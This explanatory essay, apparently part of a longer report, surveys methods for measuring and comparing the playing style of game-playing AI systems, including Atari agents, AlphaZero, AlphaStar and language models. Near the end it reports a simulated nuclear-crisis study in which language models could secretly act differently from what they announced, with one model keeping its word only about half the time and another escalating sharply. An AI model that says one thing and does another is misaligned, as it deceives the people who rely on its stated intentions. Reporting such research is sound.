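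Lin, Chiu and Wu (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games*, tried to make the measure less dependent on one choice of states. They use three levels of detail together: a single state for the whole game, the earlier million states, and a much finer set. They also convert each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, and they count the states that only one of the players visited. The resulting *Playstyle Similarity* is

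Σ exp(−D(s)/m) / (number of states that either player visited)

The sum runs over the shared states, and the average distance, m, puts different games on a comparable scale. The exponential makes the score more sensitive to small differences between similar players than to differences between players who are already far apart. Lin and colleagues chose it to match a finding from psychology that people notice a given change less when the quantities are large.

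In the example above, m is 0.92 if these two states are the only ones available, which makes the similarities 0.63 and 0.21. The overall score is their average, 0.42, if the players visited no other states. If each player also visited two states that the other did not, the sum is divided by all six states, and the score is (0.63 + 0.21)/6, or 0.14.

Counting unshared states makes the measure more accurate when different styles lead to different screens, as often happens in Atari games, but less accurate when chance decides what a player sees. In the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the original measure identified 98.9 per cent of players correctly and the new one 71.3 per cent. A difference in strength could also show up as a difference in style, since a player who loses early misses the later screens and so shares fewer states with a player who survives.

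The ten "players" of 2048 were copies of one learning program, saved after every million games of training. The original measure could therefore distinguish between these copies, which presumably differed in skill.

In Go, Lin and colleagues tested 200 people, using 100 games from each as the unknown sample and another 100 for comparison. The original measure identified up to 96.5 per cent of them from whole games and up to 97 per cent from the first ten moves alone, so openings identify people in Go much as they do in chess. From a single game, it identified only about 2 per cent. The players ranged from 1 dan to 9 dan, a wide span of amateur skill, so differences in strength may have helped to separate them.

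*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025), a doctoral dissertation by the lead researcher on both measures, places them in a broader theory. Lin treats style as the outward result of an agent's beliefs and values, and extends the measurements to the variety of strategies in a game and the balance between them. The theory makes style harder to establish, because two agents can choose the same actions for different reasons, and a measure based on actions alone cannot distinguish them.

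### Twenty agents in seven Atari games

The experiment most relevant to AI styles uses seven Atari games. For each game, Lin and colleagues took agents trained with DQN, C51, Rainbow or IQN, four algorithms that learn to predict how much reward each action will bring. DQN predicts an average, C51 and IQN predict the whole range of possible rewards, and Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN. For each algorithm, they used five agents trained from different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the chance events of its training. They treated each of the resulting 20 agents per game as having its own style.

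The test used one sample of each agent's play as the unknown and another as the reference, then checked whether the measure matched the two. A random guess would be right 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, from the 2021 paper and from the 2024 paper, which retested the same agents.

| Game | Playstyle Distance, 2021 | Playstyle Distance, 2024 | Three levels of detail, 2024 | One state only, 2024 |
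|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 98.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 25.2 |
| Breakout | 93.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 32.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 93.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Pong | 91.6 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 49.9 |
| Q*bert | 94.6 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Seaquest | 93.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 82.0 |
| Space Invaders | 79.7 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 73.1 |

The original measure was already close to perfect when Lin and colleagues reran it in 2024, so most of the improvement between the two papers did not come from the extra levels of detail.

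These scores show that changing only the random seed, while keeping the algorithm and game the same, can produce lasting and recognisable differences in how agents play. If the five agents trained with each algorithm had been indistinguishable, a measure that always identified the right algorithm would have identified the right agent only 20 per cent of the time.

It is less clear how deep that mark goes. The last column treats the whole game as one state, so it compares only how often each agent pressed each button. Those frequencies were enough to identify practically every agent in Ms. Pac-Man and Q*bert, but not in Asterix and Breakout, where the agents must have differed in what they did in particular situations.

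Atari games also contain little randomness, as Lin and colleagues note, so an agent may repeat nearly the same sequence of screens and actions in every game. Recognising that sequence is closer to recognising a memorised route than a general tendency. In some games, the recordings were too short to supply two fully separate samples of 1,024 moments, so the unknown and reference samples could share some moments, which would raise the accuracy. The test also did not match the agents for score, so differences in skill are mixed in with differences in style.

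High accuracy also does not rule out a resemblance among agents trained with the same algorithm. Each agent could be most similar to itself and next most similar to the others from its algorithm. One could test this by removing an agent's own reference sample and checking whether its nearest neighbour came from the same algorithm. By chance, this would happen about 21 per cent of the time (4 in 19).

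Neither paper tests whether an algorithm is recognisable in a game that the measure wasn't trained on. Lin and colleagues trained separate encoders for each game, on recordings from a single Rainbow agent. In 2024 they pooled all seven games into one test, but counted each of the 140 combinations of agent and game as a separate style. A DQN agent playing Pong had to be matched to that same agent playing Pong, so a match with DQN in Breakout would have counted as an error.

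Another result from the 2024 paper comes closer to showing a trait of an algorithm. Lin and colleagues took 25 games played by each algorithm, five from each of its agents, and counted how many were clearly unlike all the earlier ones. IQN had or tied for the highest count in all seven Atari games. In Asterix, all 25 of its games were distinct, compared with 6 to 9 for the other algorithms. In Pong, 9 were distinct, compared with 4 to 6 for the others. Lin and colleagues link this to the way IQN samples different attitudes to risk.

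The measured variety in agents' play follows the algorithm from one game to the next, so a tendency can persist across games. But variety doesn't show which moves the agents prefer. IQN agents could play in varied ways in every game without favouring the same kind of move in any two of them.

### Ten chess players from one AlphaZero

The Atari agents differed by accident, but in *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) deliberately tried to make AlphaZero play chess in several ways. They trained one network to act as ten players, with the player's number as an extra input. Player 0 received a reward only for the result of the game. The other nine received a mixture of that reward and a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their teammates.

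The bonus works as follows. Let ψᵢ describe how often each type of piece stands on each square when player i plays, along with the right to castle, the move that takes the king towards a corner. Let ψⱼ be the same for the teammate closest to player i, and φ the position after the current move. The bonus is

(1 − (‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖ / ℓ)³) × φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

The second factor is large for positions more typical of player i than of its closest teammate. The first factor is positive while the gap between the two players is smaller than the target ℓ, zero at ℓ, and negative beyond it. This pushes the players apart only until the gap reaches ℓ. They can then concentrate on winning, which prevents them from playing strangely just to be different.

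The ten players developed different habits. Most advanced their central pawns early, but player 5 preferred to push the pawn in front of its king's knight and bring out the bishop behind it. Player 3 castled late and sometimes on the queen's side, which is less common. In eight popular openings, the players chose different moves. Grandmasters also play all of these moves, so the differences are closer to style as defined here than anything in the Atari experiment.

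The players still agreed a good deal. Zahavy and colleagues gave them 3,233 opening positions and counted how many different moves the ten proposed in each. The average was 1.26 when each player took a single search step before choosing a move, 2.45 with 400 steps, the amount used in training, and 1.65 with 100,000. An average of 1.65 means that all ten agreed in at least a third of the positions. The fall from 2.45 to 1.65 fits the idea that deeper search leads different players to the same good move, but the players may also have varied most at 400 steps because they had trained at that setting.

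The varied team's best player was 30 Elo points stronger than an ordinary AlphaZero trained on the same number of games. When Zahavy and colleagues used the players' search results to choose among all ten, the team's advantage rose to 50 points, or a score of about 57 per cent. Different players had specialised in different openings.

So the AlphaZero algorithm does not determine a single style. A modest change to the reward led to several styles, with the network and the search almost unchanged. Sadler and Regan described the style of the AlphaZero that DeepMind trained for its matches against Stockfish, and another training run might have produced a player with different habits.

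Zahavy and colleagues provide only a hint of how much ordinary runs differ without the bonus. Several ordinary AlphaZeros trained from different seeds could solve more chess puzzles between them than one could alone, so they had different strengths and weaknesses. That difference need not affect how they choose among good moves.

The ten players may also share habits that none of these comparisons would reveal. For example, all ten might give up material more readily than Stockfish does, even if they disagree about where to castle. If AlphaZero and AlphaStar share a style, it must consist of habits like this that persist across training runs. One famous AlphaZero and a handful of AlphaStar agents are too few to identify those habits.

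## How to compare styles across games that share no moves

Playstyle Distance is undefined for AlphaZero and AlphaStar because they never meet the same situation. For the same reason, Playstyle Similarity gives any pairing of a chess player and a StarCraft player a score of 0. Lin describes this kind of measure as general, but it still compares players of the same game.

Lin and colleagues treated a whole game as one situation in some of their tests. Doing the same here would give the two players a shared situation, but they would still have no actions in common. If one player moves a knight to f6 and the other builds a Stalker, the measure provides no way to tell whether those choices are alike.

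Chess and StarCraft share no moves, so anyone comparing styles across them has to decide what in StarCraft counts as the counterpart of giving up a pawn. This is the *correspondence problem* for behaviour. Neither game has a rule that matches its actions to the other's, and different matchings can lead to different conclusions about whether the systems share a style.

General descriptions of playing style are easy to match across games but hard to quantify. Lin and colleagues mention Richard Bartle's division of players into achievers, explorers, socialisers and killers, which fits many games, although the behaviour behind each label varies between types of game. Measures made for one type of game, such as kills and deaths in a shooting game, are precise but often useless elsewhere. A cross-game feature must make sense in both games, and two researchers who apply it to the same recording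 should get the same number.

### How often matches arise by chance

Suppose someone lists ten traits of AlphaZero's play and looks for each of them in AlphaStar's. Suppose also that the descriptions are loose enough for each trait to have a one-in-four chance of seeming to match, even if the two systems have nothing in common. If the traits are independent, the chance of at least one match is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.94

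If each trait has a one-in-four chance of matching, the average number of matches is two and a half, and the chance of at least three is 47 per cent. AlphaZero and AlphaStar have three parallels (sacrifice, restriction and steady pressure), about as many as we would expect by chance on these assumptions. The one-in-four figure is only a guess, and tighter definitions would lower it. At one in ten, three or more matches would occur only 7 per cent of the time.

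Chance matches become much more common when an observer accepts several possible counterparts for the same trait. An observer looking for a sacrifice in StarCraft might accept a pair of lost Oracles, a delayed second base, or a lost battle that gained time. If each of the three has a one-in-four chance of fitting, at least one will fit with probability 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent. With ten such traits, three or more would match 98 per cent of the time.

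Judging style from famous games adds another bias. If one game in ten contains a spectacular sacrifice, a 100-game match will contain about ten such games, enough to fill a selection the size of the one DeepMind first published from AlphaZero's 2017 match. A reader of that selection could conclude that AlphaZero sacrifices in every game. Any strong player could give the same impression if an editor picked their games for beauty.

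Researchers can address these problems by writing down the traits, the counterparts and the scoring rules before they look at any games, and then scoring every game or a random sample.

### Features that make sense in both games

Here are example definitions of three cross-game features. Their thresholds are arbitrary, but a researcher would have to fix thresholds in advance.

| Feature | In chess | In StarCraft II |
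|---|---|---|
| Mobility denied | Share of the opponent's legal moves that would lower its expected score by more than 5 percentage points | Share of the opponent's army that stays near its own bases |
| Material given up for activity | Times per 100 moves that the player accepts being a pawn or more behind for at least five moves, when an about equally good move would have kept the material | Times per ten minutes that the player loses more than it destroys in a fight, when avoiding the fight would have been about as good |
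| Time between attacks | Moves between one new threat and the next | Seconds between one fight on the opponent's side of the map and the next |

The condition "about equally good" keeps blunders out of the second feature. In chess, a strong engine can check whether two moves meet this condition. StarCraft has no equally reliable tool, so researchers would probably have to train a network on recorded games to predict the result, and its errors would affect the feature.

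The same statistic can also measure different things for two players. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, by Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts, compares actions per minute in AlphaStar's second game against MaNa. In their fastest five seconds, MaNa reached a rate of 615 and AlphaStar 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game, when most of its actions needed precise timing.

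Korzekwa then tried to measure speed in combat alone, using 15 recordings of professional matches. Because players often order new units during a fight, he had to judge which bursts of activity were mainly combat, and he lists this judgement as a possible source of error. Measuring "time between attacks" would require a similar judgement. It needs a written rule for when an attack begins and ends, and at least two people should apply the rule separately, without knowing who played.

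Each feature also has to be stable, since style is a lasting tendency. A simple check is to calculate a player's value for the feature from the odd-numbered games and again from the even-numbered ones. If the two values differ as much as those of two different players, the feature mostly measures luck and should be dropped before comparing the AIs.

### Scoring each system against other players of its game

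Even well-chosen features come in different units. Seconds in StarCraft can't be set against moves in chess, but each player's distance from other players of the same game can be. If x is a player's value, μ the average of the reference group and σ the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely its members vary, then the standardised score is

z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose strong StarCraft players leave 70 seconds between attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and AlphaStar leaves 40. Its score is (40 − 70)/15, or −2. Suppose strong chess players make a new threat every 5 moves on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and AlphaZero makes one every 4.5 moves. Its score is −0.5. Both systems attack more often than strong players of the same game, but AlphaStar is much more unusual.

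The scores on all the features make up a player's profile. With invented numbers, the profiles might be:

| | Mobility denied | Material given up | Time between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1.8 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| AlphaStar | 1.5 | 0.2 | −2.0 |

One way to compare two profiles is to treat each as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the players depart from their groups in the same direction, 0 when the directions are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. For these profiles it is

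(1.8 × 1.5 + 2.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2.0) / (2.81 × 2.51) = 0.58

where 2.81 and 2.51 are the lengths of the two arrows.

A cosine of 0.58 is weak evidence of a shared style when it is based on only three features, because two random directions in three dimensions have a cosine at least that high about 21 per cent of the time. With ten independent features, this would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. More features help only if they measure different things. Ten ways of counting attacks would amount to little more than one feature.

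The cosine is also better than adding up the products of the scores, because it ignores how unusual the players are and compares only the direction in which they differ from their groups. The sum of the products grows with the length of the arrows, so two AIs that were both very unusual, but in unrelated ways, would get a large positive or negative result. Almost half the time, they would look like the most similar pair of players in the study.

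### A permutation test

Real features are never quite independent, and players don't vary in purely random directions. A *permutation test* is therefore better than a formula, because it compares the two AIs with actual pairs of players.

Suppose there are 20 chess players, one of them AlphaZero and 19 of them human, and 20 StarCraft players, one of them AlphaStar and 19 of them human. The test has four steps:

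1. Score every player, human or AI, against the other 19 players of the same game.
2. Pair every chess player with every StarCraft player, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 pairs.
3. Calculate the cosine for each pair.
4. Count how many of the 400 pairs are at least as similar as AlphaZero and AlphaStar, including that pair itself, and divide by 400.

The result is the *p-value*, the probability that the AI pair would rank at least this high if being an AI made no difference to a player's profile. If seven other pairs are at least as similar, the p-value is 8/400, or 0.02. If the AI pair is the most similar, it is 1/400, or 0.0025, the smallest this design can produce.

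Small groups limit what a study can detect. With one AI and three humans in each game, there are only 16 cross-game pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.06. The result would miss the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the two AIs had identical profiles.

Comparing more games allows a much smaller p-value. With 20 players in each of four games, say chess, Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, a researcher can pick one player from each game in 20⁴ = 160,000 ways. The researcher measures the similarity of each combination by averaging the cosines of its six pairs of players. If the four AIs form the most similar combination, the p-value is 1/160,000, or about six in a million.

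That number would be weaker evidence than it looks, because it would rest on only four AIs. If the Go and chess players were AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which have closely related designs, their similarity could raise the average even if the other two systems resembled none of the others. A report of the test should therefore give all six cosines. A low p-value also doesn't show what caused a similarity, and the most obvious alternative cause is playing strength.

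### When the AI is simply stronger

In most games, better players probably leave their opponents with fewer good moves, attack more often and survive risks that would defeat others. If so, and if AlphaZero is better than all 19 chess players and AlphaStar is better than all 19 StarCraft players, both AIs will score high for mobility denied and low for time between attacks. Their profiles will then be similar, and the AI pair could rank first out of 400. The p-value would be correct evidence that the AIs differ from the humans in a similar direction, but the difference would be in skill rather than style.

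The human players can show whether this is happening. If the strongest human chess and StarCraft players also have similar profiles, and weaker pairs do not, the features are measuring strength. A researcher could then estimate how each feature changes with rating and subtract the expected change. But this works only within the range of ratings in the sample. No human has played chess at AlphaZero's level, so the correction for AlphaZero would be an extrapolation.

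It is better to compare players who are equally strong to begin with. On the Elo scale, a gap of d points gives the stronger player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

which is 91 per cent for 400 points and 55 per cent for 35 points. A reference group whose members are all within 35 points of the AI would leave little room for skill to explain a difference.

AlphaStar can be compared with human players of similar strength. Korzekwa estimated in September 2019 that the version then playing on the public ladder won most of its games against Grandmasters, the top 200 players in each region, but would not have been the favourite in a rematch with TLO. AlphaZero's only equals are other computer programs. Because the reference groups would differ in this way, a trait common to all computer programs would show up in AlphaStar's profile but not in AlphaZero's.

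One option is to weaken AlphaZero by reducing its search until strong humans score about half the points against it. But search affects which moves AlphaZero chooses as well as how good they are. The ten AlphaZero players that Zahavy and colleagues trained disagreed with one another most at an intermediate amount of search. A researcher would need to repeat the test with several amounts of search and check that the profile keeps the same direction.

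Players with the same rating can also have different strengths. Korzekwa found that in each of AlphaStar's five wins over MaNa, its fastest five seconds of combat were never much below 500 actions a minute. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat, and he was not confident that any had exceeded 400 to 450 without needless actions or orders to their bases. A system like AlphaStar could have the same rating as a human while planning worse and fighting faster. How often it attacked would then depend partly on how fast it could control its units, so researchers should match players for combat speed as well as rating.

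A player's apparent style also depends on whether it is ahead. AlphaGo looked calm when it was winning and wild when the game was close. The features should therefore come only from play where neither side has a clear lead. Otherwise, a player who is usually ahead will be compared with players who are not.

### Controls

The study would need other comparison players, because a likeness between two AIs and a difference from humans could have several sources.

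Comparison with strong programs that do not learn would show whether a trait is specific to learning systems or common to computers generally. In chess, the control could be an older version of Stockfish, such as the hand-tuned one that AlphaZero beat. Newer versions are unsuitable because Stockfish has used a learned neural network to score positions since 2020. If the older Stockfish differs from humans in the same direction as AlphaZero, learning is not the cause.

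StarCraft has no equally good experimental control. Korzekwa describes simple programs that direct dozens of units individually, in ways no human could, but cannot beat a highly skilled player. Researchers could still have such a program handle the units while a strong human player chooses the strategy, to show how much of AlphaStar's apparent style comes from its handling of units.

Human experts make up the main reference group, and some of them should play both games so that the researcher can check the method. Suppose 20 people have each played enough chess and StarCraft to produce a profile in each game. For each person, the researcher finds the StarCraft profile most similar to their chess profile. By chance, about one of the 20 would be matched with their own StarCraft profile. If the method does no better than that, either people don't carry a style from one game to another or the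 features can't detect it. In either case, failing to find a common style in the AIs would be very weak evidence that they don't have one.

Several training runs of each system are necessary because the random seed alone made Atari agents recognisable. With five AlphaZeros and five AlphaStars, a researcher could see whether the runs of each system differ less from one another than from the other players. Averaging the runs into a single profile for each system keeps the number of pairs at 400. Counting each run as a separate player would allow far smaller p-values, but it would exaggerate the evidence because runs of one program are not independent in the way that five people are.

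All players of a game should meet opponents of equal strength and, as far as possible, the same ones.

Judges could rate anonymous players on fixed scales, such as patient to impatient, to cover aspects of style that no formula captures. A researcher could then run the same permutation test on the ratings. Each game should have its own judges, because someone who rated players in both games might carry an impression of "the AI" from one to the other.

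It is difficult to keep StarCraft judges from recognizing which players are AIs. When AlphaStar played anonymously on the ladder, the Dutch player Lowko noticed an opponent doing strange things in a lost position, such as lifting its buildings off the ground. The recording showed that this opponent had never used control groups, the hot keys with which people select their units. Korzekwa knew of nobody at a high level who plays without them. Researchers would have to hide such signs of the interface, cut the final stages of lost games, and then ask the judges to guess which players were AIs. Guesses better than chance would show that the judges were not blind, but they would not be evidence of a common style, because AlphaZero and AlphaStar could be recognizable for completely different reasons.

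### AlphaZero in nine variants of chess

No published study appears to have run this test on chess and StarCraft. In the nearest experiment, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) kept the board and pieces of chess and changed one rule at a time to find variants that people might enjoy playing. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was one of the researchers and assessed the games.

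Researchers trained a new AlphaZero from random weights for ordinary chess and for each of nine variants, using the same settings and a million training steps each time. Each AlphaZero then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and another 1,000 at one minute per move. AlphaZero tends to repeat itself, so they made it choose the first 20 moves of each game (10 per player) partly at random.

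This design already includes two of the controls. The opponents are equally strong because they are copies of one system, and the training method is the same for every variant. Differences between the variants must therefore come from the rules or from chance differences between training runs.

| Variant | Rule change | White's score at 1 second per move | Candidate moves per turn | Knight, in pawns | Queen, in pawns |
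|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | None | 51.8% | 4.2 | 3.05 | 9.50 |
| No castling | Players may never castle | 53.3% | 4.0 | 2.97 | 9.49 |
| No castling (10) | Players may not castle in their first ten moves | 51.0% | 4.0 | 3.14 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 51.6% | 7.0 | 2.95 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate wins | Leaving the opponent without a legal move wins instead of drawing | 53.0% | 4.3 | 2.95 | 8.96 |
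| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 4.0 | 2.25 | 7.12 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from their first two rows | 53.6% | 4.9 | 2.72 | 8.30 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may step backwards | 51.1% | 5.0 | 2.65 | 9.39 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may step sideways | 52.8% | 5.5 | 1.80 | 5.92 |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 4.0 | 3.10 | 9.42 |

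The column of candidate moves comes close to being a ready-made cross-game feature. Tomašev and colleagues start from the probability p(a) that the network gives each move before it searches, and define the number of candidate moves as

m = exp(−Σ p(a) log p(a))

If the network divides its probability equally among three moves, m is 3. The table gives the average implied by their totals for the first 20 turns. The same formula works for any policy that gives probabilities, including AlphaStar's. To measure style with m, a researcher would need comparable probabilities for other players, perhaps from networks trained to imitate them.

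#### The obstacle in miniature

Tomašev and colleagues also measured how different the openings were in two variants. If p(s) is the probability of a sequence of moves s in one variant and q(s) its probability in the other, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

D = Σ p(s) log (p(s) / q(s))

The divergence is 0 when the two networks give every sequence the same probability, and it grows as sequences typical of p become less likely under q. The divergence from ordinary chess to the variant in which stalemate wins was 2.6, compared with 5.2 to Self-capture and 24.2 to Pawn-sideways.

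The divergence is infinite if p contains a move that is illegal in q, because q(s) is then 0. Tomašev and colleagues avoided this by always starting from the game with fewer legal moves, so they measured from ordinary chess to Torpedo and from No castling to ordinary chess. Neither direction works for chess and StarCraft, because the two games share no moves.

Another of their measures stays finite even then. It takes the larger of the two players' probabilities for each move, and uses these to count how many more candidate moves a player of one variant would have to consider in the other. But if two games have no moves in common, the result depends only on how many candidates each player has, so it can't be used to tell whether they choose moves in a similar style.

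#### The same sacrifice at different prices

The piece values show how easily a cross-game feature can go wrong. To estimate them, Tomašev and colleagues predicted the result of each game from the difference in the number of pieces:

predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + w₃ × bishops + w₄ × rooks + w₅ × queens)

Here "pawns" is the player's number of pawns minus the opponent's, and likewise for the other pieces. The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The weights w were chosen to bring the predictions as close as possible to the real results, then divided by the weight of a pawn. For ordinary chess, this gave piece values close to the traditional ones.

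In Pawn-sideways, a knight was worth only 1.8 pawns, and AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns. Under the traditional values, each of these trades would count as a sacrifice of three points for two, but under the values for that variant, AlphaZero came out slightly ahead. A measure of material given up therefore has to use values that fit the game in question. This applies even more to StarCraft, where the value of a Stalker changes with the player's control and the opponent's army. The Pawn-sideways values come from AlphaZero's own games, so they may partly reflect its habits.

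#### Habits that followed AlphaZero from one variant to another

Kramnik's impressions varied with the rules. He found Torpedo tactical and favourable to whoever attacks first, and No castling sharper than ordinary chess, with both sides attacking at once. Pawn one square was slow and positional. When AlphaZero could not castle for ten moves, it chose quiet openings and waited. Pawn-sideways seemed the most "alien" to him. An expert described games produced by a single training method in nearly opposite terms, so it is hard to argue that the method imposes one recognisable style. AlphaZero could still have a subtler tendency that these differences hide, because the rules themselves affect play, and humans would presumably also play slowly with slow pawns. Separating AlphaZero's influence from that of the rules would require a reference group of other players using the same rules.

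AlphaZero played as if it made no difference how it won, and it did so in more than one chess variant. In Self-capture it occasionally captured its own queen, mostly when it was already winning and had no need to. In the variant where stalemate wins, it often stalemated its opponent when it could have given checkmate, and stalemates made up 37 per cent of the decisive games. Tomašev and colleagues explain that its training gave no incentive to win quickly. AlphaGo similarly gave away points late in its Go games, probably for the same reason.

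Indifference in won positions may be the best candidate for a trait some of these systems share across games, and it is nearly the opposite of "relentless". Researchers could measure it by the extra moves a player takes to finish a won game in chess, and by the extra minutes in StarCraft. But nobody has compared the systems with a reference group on this trait, and humans also dawdle when they are winning.

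Counting an AI's habits without comparing them with other players' habits can be misleading. In the No castling variant, AlphaZero often advanced the pawn in front of its king's rook, as it had in its games against Stockfish. But in that variant the advance also gives the rook a way out, since the king cannot castle. Vladimir Kramnik began a fast game against Boris Gelfand by pushing this pawn two squares. Either the rules make the move attractive to any good player, or Kramnik had picked it up from AlphaZero.

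#### What the experiment could not test

The study had no human reference group, because hardly anyone had played these variants. The first No castling tournament, in Chennai in January 2020, did produce some human games, 89 per cent of which had a winner. Tomašev and colleagues analyse two games, in which AlphaZero disagreed with the professionals mainly about when and how to bring the king to safety. Two games between people new to the rules aren't enough to show how strong humans usually play.

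Tomašev and colleagues also had no other players to rate the new AlphaZeros against, and they assumed that all ten were about equally strong. That is reasonable for such small rule changes, but untested. They describe only one trained system for each variant, so some of the differences between variants may be ones that would also appear between two runs of the same variant. Finally, Kramnik knew that he was looking at AlphaZero's games.

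Most of these gaps would take less work to fill than a study of StarCraft. Programmers could adapt several conventional chess engines to the nine variants as a reference group, then train AlphaZero five times on each variant. The permutation test could show whether AlphaZero differs from the engines in the same direction under every set of rules. If the direction varies even among games with the same board and pieces, there would be little reason to expect a consistent difference to extend to StarCraft.

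## Testing for a common style in language models that play many games

AlphaZero needed a new network for each game, so its chess and shogi habits belong, in effect, to different players. A single language model can play chess, poker and a bargaining game, and many models can play the same set of games. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are neural networks that first learn to predict text and are then trained as helpful assistants. If the *prompt*, the text a model receives, describes a game and the current position, the model can reply with a move.

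### What a models-by-games design can separate

Suppose researchers measure how aggressive several models are in several games, and turn each result into a standardised score against human players of that game. The score of model m in game g has five parts:

z(m, g) = c + a(m) + b(g) + i(m, g) + noise

Here c is the average over all models and games, a(m) is what model m adds in every game, b(g) is what game g adds for every model, and i(m, g) is peculiar to one model in one game. With invented numbers and no noise:

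| | Poker | Diplomacy | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Model C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

The nine scores average 1, so c is 1, which means these models are on average one standard deviation more aggressive than people. In every game, Model A scores 1 above the models' average and Model C scores 1 below it, so each also has a consistent style of its own.

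The claim that game-playing AIs share a style is about c, while consistency within one model is about a(m). If every score in the table were 1 lower, Models A and C would keep their individual styles, but the models as a group would no longer differ from people. The group's difference from people must also hold across games, because models that were very aggressive in poker and slightly timid in other games could still have a positive average.

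Language models have read much of the same human writing, so they are "separately trained" only in a loose sense. Even a large c would therefore be weak evidence about AlphaZero, which learned without human games.

### Shared ability is not shared style

Most multi-game tests of language models measure how well they play. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) looks for what performance in different games has in common by *low-rank factorisation*, which approximates a large table of scores with a few hidden abilities:

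score(m, g) ≈ Σ u(m, k) × v(k, g)

The sum runs over the abilities k, where u(m, k) is how much of ability k model m has and v(k, g) is how much game or test g rewards it. One of the resulting abilities corresponds to coding.

This analysis uses only results, so it can't distinguish a player who bluffs often from one who folds patiently and wins the same amount. A similar analysis of style would need a table of choices instead of results.

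*GENSTRAT* (2026) splits the playing strength of 12 models in 50 games into the parts described above. The variance between models was 0.76, and the variance specific to pairings of model and game was 0.26. The second figure was 0.48 before correction for noise, so nearly half of the apparent specialisation was noise. The ratio of the second variance to the first was 0.34, but it rose to 0.65, with a very wide margin of error, when the analysis left out Llama 3.3 70B. A study of style with three or four models could be even more sensitive to one unusual model.

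### Fingerprints in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of a repeated version of this game. Most had 24 players, a mixture of language models and simple programs such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. After each round-robin, successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The models received identical prompts, which included the chance that the match would end after each round and an instruction to maximise their score.

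Payne and Alloui-Cros describe each model's "strategic fingerprint" by how often it cooperated after each possible result of the previous round. These are the figures, in per cent, for two of the models:

| Model | Chance of ending | All rounds | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 87.6 | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 87.1 | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 |
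| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 95.7 | 100 | 16.7 | Never occurred |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 85.2 | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 76.8 | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini and GPT cooperated about equally often when matches were long. They differed mainly in forgiveness, and Gemini was less forgiving in every tournament.

Their opposite reactions to short matches partly reflect a difference in skill. Against an opponent who never forgives, a defector gains 2 points immediately (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). Defection therefore scores more if the players can expect less than one later round. They can expect a third of a round when the match has a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, and three rounds when the chance is 25 per cent. GPT kept cooperating in the short matches anyway and died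 out by the third phase. Because it was told to maximise points, this looks like a weakness rather than a preference among equally good moves.

The fingerprints also changed with the opponents. In a tournament with fewer simple programs, Claude 3 Haiku joined the other two models. GPT cooperated 47.3 per cent of the time after being exploited, three times its earlier rate when the game had the same chance of ending. Gemini's rate was 9.1 per cent and Claude's was 62.6 per cent. GPT still cooperated more often than Gemini, but its rate rose by more than the original gap between them. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each set-up only once.

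All three models almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation, except for Gemini in the shortest matches. But the tournament's Bayesian program, which estimates its opponent's strategy and responds to it, did the same 99.6 per cent of the time, so this habit is not specific to language models.

### The same families in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, the two models in a game each announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, with 1,000 for all-out war, but showed the models only descriptions.

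Payne reports "striking parallels" with the characters in the earlier tournaments. For Claude and GPT, at least, the details make this doubtful:

| Family | Prisoner's dilemma, 2025 | Nuclear crises, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini cooperated however soon the match was likely to end | GPT-5.2 was restrained without a deadline and escalated sharply with one |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash was unforgiving and adapted to the length of the match | Gemini 3 Flash was erratic and did what it had announced only half the time |
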